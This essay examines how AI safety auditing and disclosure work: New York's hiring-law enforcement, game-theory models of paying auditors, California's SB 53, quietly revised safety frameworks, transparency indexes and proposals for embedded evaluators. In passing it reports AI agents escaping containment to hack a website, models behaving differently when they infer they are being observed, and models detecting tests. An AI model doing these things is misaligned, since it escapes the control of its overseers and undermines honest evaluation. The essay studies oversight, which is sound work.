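In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. His staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's own reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased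 risk for employers* (2026). In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said the department particularly struggled to spot violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted audits.

These were possible violations, since the comptroller's staff also had to work out which tools the law covers. But both teams looked at the same companies, so the difference between 17 and one suggests that the department was missing possible violations.

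The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to improve. DLA Piper warned employers to expect stricter enforcement, though it is unclear how much stricter enforcement has become. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The city could learn from the study how employers use these tools, but the study won't by itself make anyone publish an audit.

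### Paying auditors to catch unsafe AI

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to show how a government's bounty for each unsafe AI company a private auditor catches can backfire when some auditors are much more careful than others.

In the model, an auditor first chooses to be careful or careless. Being careful costs 1 unit of money and gives a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless auditor spends nothing extra and catches nobody. AI companies see which kind of auditor they have, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Skipping safety work gets a product to market faster but risks a disaster. A company caught skipping it has to slow down.

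The government can't tell which auditors are careful, but it can learn later that an auditor missed something. It could pay auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. Or it could pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back from those who let an unsafe company through, a scheme Bova and colleagues call "Vigilant Incentives". The table gives the auditor's profit under each scheme.

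| What AI companies do | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because there careful auditing changes what companies do. With a bounty, a careful auditor loses 1 unit because the companies respond by developing safely and she catches nobody. Auditors learn to be careless, and the companies stop developing safely. A bigger bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of 5 units, a careful auditor would make 2 units from companies that never develop safely, but she would still catch nobody among companies that respond to careful auditing.

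With vigilant payments, the careful auditor keeps her 1.2 units when the companies behave, while the careless one loses the money because she missed an unsafe company. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is the careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. That threshold is 1 unit if *p* is zero and about 1.1 units if *p* is 30%.

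The top row shows that if companies always develop safely, careless auditors still earn more than careful ones. Auditors then become careless, and companies may return to unsafe development. In the model, vigilant payments reduce unsafe conduct but don't eliminate it.

The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), adds several tests. If 20% of the money goes to bounties, the scheme becomes unstable, though 10% does less harm. Fines for auditors who miss a disaster can drive out careless auditing, but careful auditors might also quit if they think they could be fined for an honest miss. Vigilant payments work less well with ten AI companies than with fifty, which is a concern for frontier AI, where there are only a handful.

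Bounties may still be useful for a short time when unsafe conduct is common, since there are plenty of companies to catch. But they also give auditors a reason to exaggerate, which is a bigger problem where people disagree about what counts as unsafe.

### When auditing makes companies too cautious

In the model, paying auditors too much can also do harm, by slowing companies down when the risk is too low to justify it. Suppose a company that skips safety work develops *s* times as fast and has a probability *q* of avoiding disaster. Ignoring the cost of safety work, which is small compared with the prize for winning the race, the companies as a group do better if they all develop safely when *q* × *s* is below 1. But without auditors, they settle on safe development only when *q* × *s* is below 1/3. (*Both eyes open* prints both inequalities backwards, but this version fits its payoffs.)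 Auditing is useful when *q* × *s* is between 1/3 and 1, where the companies would gain from safety but competition stops them from choosing it.

If skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, auditors are useful when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. If it makes the company four times as fast, the range is 75% to 92%. In their example of a language model with a 50% risk of disaster and a fourfold speed advantage, Bova and colleagues conclude that auditing would mainly slow down useful work.

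That conclusion sounds absurd, since few people would accept a 50% chance of disaster to get a chatbot sooner. The basic model reaches it by counting a disaster only as a loss to the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of having the technology early, auditing becomes much more valuable and larger payments are easier to justify. Most of the harm from a dangerous frontier model would fall on outsiders, so excessive caution is probably a smaller worry for such models than the basic model suggests. It is a more serious worry for a funder of small university models that can't do much damage.

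### Auditors for AI safety

The Gujarat scheme resembles vigilant payments, because the pool paid auditors regardless of what they found and paid less to those whose readings proved wrong. An AI safety funder could copy most of it. In the earlier example, auditing 35 of a hundred grants cost $700,000. The funder could take $7,000 from each grant before paying it out, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the audits. At the same price per audit, the seven repeats would cost another $140,000, bringing the total to 1.7% of the $50 million budget.

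This would be quite different from present practice, in which frontier AI companies hire their own outside auditors. Even under Navaie's code, a team normally commissions its own hostile replication, although a lottery would send some claims to other verifiers.

A funder can also avoid New York's mistakes fairly cheaply. It could require every grantee to file something, even if only a signed explanation of why they think the rule doesn't apply to them, and have its auditors check some of these explanations. The auditor should send the report straight to the funder, so that a team can't pay for an audit and then hide a bad result.

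The re-measurement is harder to copy in AI auditing. Auditors and colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and standard procedures, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. One mismatch might be bad luck, but a large average gap over many readings was good evidence of cheating. AI auditing has few such standards. New York's rules specify the ratios to report but let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

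Rerunning our team's 400 prompts would still work, since two honest auditors should get nearly the same refusal rate. But when auditors look for any way to get the model to help with a cyberattack, one good auditor may find a way in two days while another searches honestly for two weeks and finds nothing. Paying them for agreement would push both towards simple tests that are easy to repeat and away from exploratory work, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

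For that kind of work, a funder could test auditors on flaws it already knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI funder could train a few models to misbehave in particular circumstances, mix them with the real ones and count how many each auditor catches. Auditors might get good at finding planted flaws and still miss natural ones, so the funder would have to keep changing the planted ones. Even so, a funder would learn more from an auditor who finds three of ten planted flaws than from one who has never reported a problem.

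Surprise visits are also less useful for testing AI models. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their filters for the day, so the colleges came unannounced. An AI model may detect a test even if it is unannounced.

Vigilant payments also depend on someone eventually discovering what the auditor missed. Suppose careful work costs an auditor $20,000 more than careless work. If every missed danger is discovered, a payment of just over $20,000 is enough to make care worthwhile. If only one in four is discovered, a careless auditor usually keeps the payment, so it has to exceed $80,000. For a rare catastrophe, the first evidence of a careless audit might be the catastrophe, so a funder would have to rely on planted flaws and repeated audits to find careless auditors sooner.

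## Public disclosure by frontier AI companies

A university team has to accept repeated audits and planted flaws if its funder insists on them. Frontier AI companies don't rely on research grants, so their disclosures depend on a few new laws, their promises to governments and their own judgement. Their most important disclosure is the safety framework, in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies have published one since a summit in Seoul in 2024. A framework is the industry's closest equivalent to a safety contract, but the company writes it alone and can change it.

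### What California requires

The main American law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The heaviest duties fall on companies that took in more than $500 million in the previous year, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, and that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes what these companies must do:

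- They publish a safety framework and update it every year. It has to cover independent assessments, internal governance and protection of unreleased models against theft.
- Before they release a new frontier model, they publish a report on its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of their tests for catastrophic risk.
- They report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

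Companies must also follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation and notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, if postponing a release for safety tests cost the company 1% of a week's revenue, it would lose $3.8 million. A company that cared only about money would rather pay the fine than delay the release, even if it were certain to be caught, unless the attorney general counted several violations.

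New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European system differs in two ways. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send every new version of their framework to a regulator, the AI Office, within five business days, so someone is responsible for reading it. The EU's AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $600 million for the same company.

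SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a false statement in a safety report would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

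### A hack below the reporting threshold

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured, which may explain the decision. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill.

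Outsiders learned about the hack in other ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated it and published a report in August. Cotra (2026), who worked on the report, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR described its methods but did not share its prompts.

In November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. According to the guide, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better laws. The guide describes SB 53 as "a critical first step" but recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

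The guide does not measure whether companies changed their conduct in the law's first year. It still treats basic matters, such as which companies to cover and how detailed a framework should be, as choices for California to make. Verification therefore seems much less developed than the part of the scheme that relies on trust. Staffing may be one reason, since one person who worked on the guide has since joined the office that receives California's incident reports and others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

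### Frameworks that change quietly

A company that must follow its framework can avoid a violation by changing the framework first. SB 53 requires the company to publish a materially changed version within 30 days, along with a justification. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how much readers can learn from these justifications. He collected the published frameworks of all 12 companies, compared 12 pairs of successive versions and traced what happened to each commitment.

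For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account of the revision. These accounts did not identify 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. For 134 of those changes, the company mentioned the general kind of commitment but not how it had changed, and for the other 118 it mentioned neither. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's thresholds included a danger threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The next version compares the pace only with "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

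Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 commitments, and including those lowers the share to about 48%. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. In their accounts of the changes, they did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

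SB 53 has not obviously helped. The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but that effect may be small because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, though not of its largest one.

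The study is weaker because Zhu settled the disputed cases himself and the other coders were all Claude models, made by one of the companies he was studying. But two other Claude models gave similar overall results on a sample.

Companies also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number, and two of those replacements contained material changes. A public log of hashes would have exposed all nine replacements immediately, but readers would still have had to compare the files to find out which changes were material.

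### Why Anthropic loosened its promises

Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policies committed it to pause development if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Gallagher quotes two people at the company explaining why. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

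Karnofsky's account is useful evidence because he supports such commitments. It describes what Campbell's law would predict. Once a test result could stop a company from selling its product, people had a strong reason to want a particular result, and the company ran the test itself.

Gallagher also criticizes Anthropic's response to SB 53, which she sees as an attempt to promise as little as possible. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. The more detailed scaling policy remained voluntary.

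Although the new document is worse in some respects, it commits Anthropic, according to Zhu, to publish a list of changes with each update, which SB 53 doesn't require. But Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions from the website that hosts it, so readers couldn't check the list against the texts. Gallagher's general point seems right. If the state can punish a company only for breaking promises it wrote itself, a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less. A law could avoid this by setting a minimum that every framework must meet.

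### Allegations of hollow compliance

Gallagher describes three other cases, drawing on work by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The companies' answers below come from her account.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after its own deadline. It said that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%, just under the limit.

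Google promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had run further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model.

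In the same month, OpenAI released a coding model it rated highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

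The xAI case is the clearest, because the limit and the score were both public and the framework apparently made no exception for coding models. Google is under suspicion mainly because of timing. The difference between its two scores also overstates the improvement, because Deep Think uses more computing on each answer than the ordinary model does. But Google's promise was about performance, so a large enough improvement should have led to new evaluations even if the underlying model was the same. The dispute is therefore over what Google tested and when. An outsider with access to its records could probably settle it quickly.

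All three disputes arose partly because outsiders could compare the companies' conduct with what the companies had disclosed, so disclosure worked in this respect. But Gallagher reports no penalty in any of the cases, and all three models stayed on the market long enough for the disputes to take place.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have tried to measure disclosure more systematically. Their index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about one of its leading models, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for training or who tested the model before release. Two people score each answer separately, and the company can then object or publish more information.

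| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 40.7 | 95 |

The index has made companies disclose more. In 2024 they published new information on an average of 16.6 questions, partly because the researchers asked for it. In 2025 their replies to the first round of scoring raised the average score by almost ten points (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But companies have become less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

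The drop from 58 to about 40 does not mean that disclosure fell by a third, because the criteria also changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes this change when it reports the drop. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new and nine were the same as before. Some had become harder. A company could previously get a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained into the model.

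The researchers also scored a different set of companies each year. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49, so roughly two thirds of the 17-point drop came from the change in companies. The rest came from Meta and Mistral, which fell by 29 and 37 points, since the other seven companies rose slightly on average. Some companies still disclosed less than before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy use and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but not for its model in 2025.

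No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the 2025 questions to 41 releases from 17 model families, using documents available by the end of August 2026. Asking the same questions about one company's successive models is a better way to track changes over time, but this audit covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out safety training.

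A high score is also weak evidence of safety, because a company gets the point for publishing its tests for dangerous abilities whether the results are reassuring or alarming. IBM got the record score of 95, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. Most companies publish results of safety tests, but they often leave out the details that an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

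The index might be more useful if it were designed around particular readers. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), who have worked on corporate sustainability reporting, point out that investors, officials and safety researchers need different information. A safety researcher, for example, cares a great deal about whether a company has released its test prompts but gets nothing from its organisation chart, yet the index gives one point for each. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want AI companies to report on a regular schedule and in a standard format, so that readers can compare companies with each other and over time.

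### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included having people attack their models to find flaws, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 parts and looked for evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

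The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, though Apple had had only five months. The companies scored worst on protecting models from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

These figures measure public evidence of compliance, which may be quite different from actual compliance. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The high scores are also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues counted actions since 2023 that matched a commitment, and OpenAI, for example, might well have tested its models for flaws without promising the White House anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

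A precise promise is easier to check, at least for people inside the company. OpenAI said it would give its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) reports that the team received 1% or 2%. Outsiders could not have learned this from anything the company published.

### How much an auditor can see

Auditors could examine such records without making them public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" indicating how much confidence an audit deserves.

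| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, in which auditors study particular systems and rely heavily on information from the company | Recommended now for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider range of systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
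| 4 | Enough access to rule out any important deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help with a common problem. A company can say that outsiders have tested its model even if they had only a few days and no access to its records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview a company's staff and see how it trains its models, divides up its computing power and makes decisions. An audit would also lapse when the facts behind it change. Under that rule, Google could not have cited an audit of one model when it released another.

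They also want a body that audits the auditors and can take away their accreditation. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, so they would benefit if companies had to buy audits. Even so, they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are paid could matter a lot.

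On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove sensitive or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Krywko reported some objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, said that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

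Under such terms, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction was justified without seeing what it covered. Evaluators could partly solve this by publishing the number of redactions and a reason for each, much like the restriction log in Navaie's code. They could also disclose when a redaction removed something that affected their conclusion. They would also need the right to publish promptly, because a warning is much less useful to a model's customers if it appears a month after release.

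Access doesn't guarantee that auditors see a model's usual behaviour. Researchers at Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it can't tell that it is being watched. But Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce warns that sampling everyday use won't reveal problems that haven't happened yet.

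### Deadlines under the White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the Trump administration. The accord set no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to some. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

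These are mostly deadlines for setting things up. A journalist can easily find out in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the companies have set no date for an auditor to finish, and they write their own minimum standards. A company could meet every deadline with an auditor who has barely started work. If the White House wants more, it should ask for the date of the first report and a list of the records the auditor will see.

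### Auditing before there are standards

Cotra worries that people are talking about verification too early. Accountants can check a company's accounts because they have agreed on the rules those accounts should follow. AI companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and nobody has a settled way to measure that risk. They publish results from tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on those tests. An auditor could therefore confirm the results without knowing how much they show about the risk.

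Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, proposing explanations for a model's behaviour, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible so that readers could reach their own conclusions. Rival companies could copy methods that work, academics could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators did good work. Cotra's own organisation, METR, does this kind of work, so she is also describing its strengths.

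Brundage and colleagues had partly answered this objection in January. Besides confirming what a company says, their auditors could choose their own measures and would compare the company's practices with the best in the industry. Gallagher goes further and wants an independent body to write the standards, as one does for American financial accounts. She agrees with Cotra that an audit is worth little if the standard is weak, since an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed a framework designed to be easy to follow.

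A more practical reply is that many disputes don't depend on the science of AI risk. An auditor could find out today which model Google tested, whether a company ran the evaluations it had promised, and how much computing its safety team received. These checks would make it riskier for a company to publish false statements about the work, though they wouldn't show that a model is safe. Cotra's objection is much stronger against an auditor who certifies that the overall risk is acceptable.

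### Whether staff can correct the record

Evaluators depend on employees who tell them what to look for, and Chiodo thinks access to people matters more than access to documents. An employee may also be the only person who can see that a published safety report is wrong. A company can reasonably limit what staff tell outsiders to protect its secrets. But if the limits are vague, a researcher who finds an error has to consider whether she could lose her job for telling an evaluator about it in the wrong way.

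SB 53 may not do much to reassure an employee who is asked to speak to an outside evaluator. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to outside evaluators. A company could fix this by agreeing in writing that staff may answer its evaluators' questions, and by telling staff in advance which secrets they must leave out. Evaluators could then report any attempt to stop an employee from talking to them.

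### Rewards for safety

Arbel proposes rewarding companies for safety, since fines are small and federal politicians are reluctant to regulate. The government would offer tax credits for safety research, as it does for research into drugs for rare diseases. Customers could also get a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using AI that has passed a safety certification. Companies with a good safety record would get priority for government contracts, and a few would receive a presidential medal. Brundage and colleagues also propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

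The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research, because work that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more useful too. Arbel admits this but thinks companies would have no reason to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. However, they could divert it without an elaborate scheme, by relabelling work they already do. A company that already spends $100 million a year on reliability could call that work safety research and collect $20 million from a 20% credit without doing any new research. A credit that covered only spending above last year's level would reduce this waste, though the company could still relabel more of its existing work each year.

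Arbel also argues that companies can't easily game prestige, because they can't consistently fake the achievements that put them at the top of a public leaderboard. That is too optimistic when the leaderboard consists of tests that companies can train for. As evidence for awards, he notes that worksites in a voluntary American safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industry average, but a site needs a good safety record to join.

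Procurement seems more promising, because a government can require a specific audit before it signs a contract and check again before it renews. It would work like a funding tie for companies that don't take grants. The pressure it creates depends on how much the contracts are worth to the company. These rewards are proposals, and nobody has tested whether they would make AI companies do more safety work.

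### Whether the research has changed

No study appears to have isolated an effect of disclosure on how frontier companies train or test their models. Zhu measured changes in promises, Wan and colleagues measured disclosure, and Wang and colleagues measured public evidence of compliance. A company could improve on all three measures without doing any more testing.

Research appears to have changed in at least one case. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. The incidents themselves seem a likelier cause than any duty to publish, though publicity about them may have added to the pressure.

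Evaluators placed inside the companies, as Amodei proposed, could find better evidence. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, so the evaluators could use a company's internal records from before and after January 2026 to compare the models the law covers with the smaller ones it doesn't. If the company began to run more tests or delay more releases only for the larger models, the law would be a plausible cause. But a careful company would have tested the larger models more anyway because they are more capable, so the evaluators would need to look for a change that began when the law took effect.
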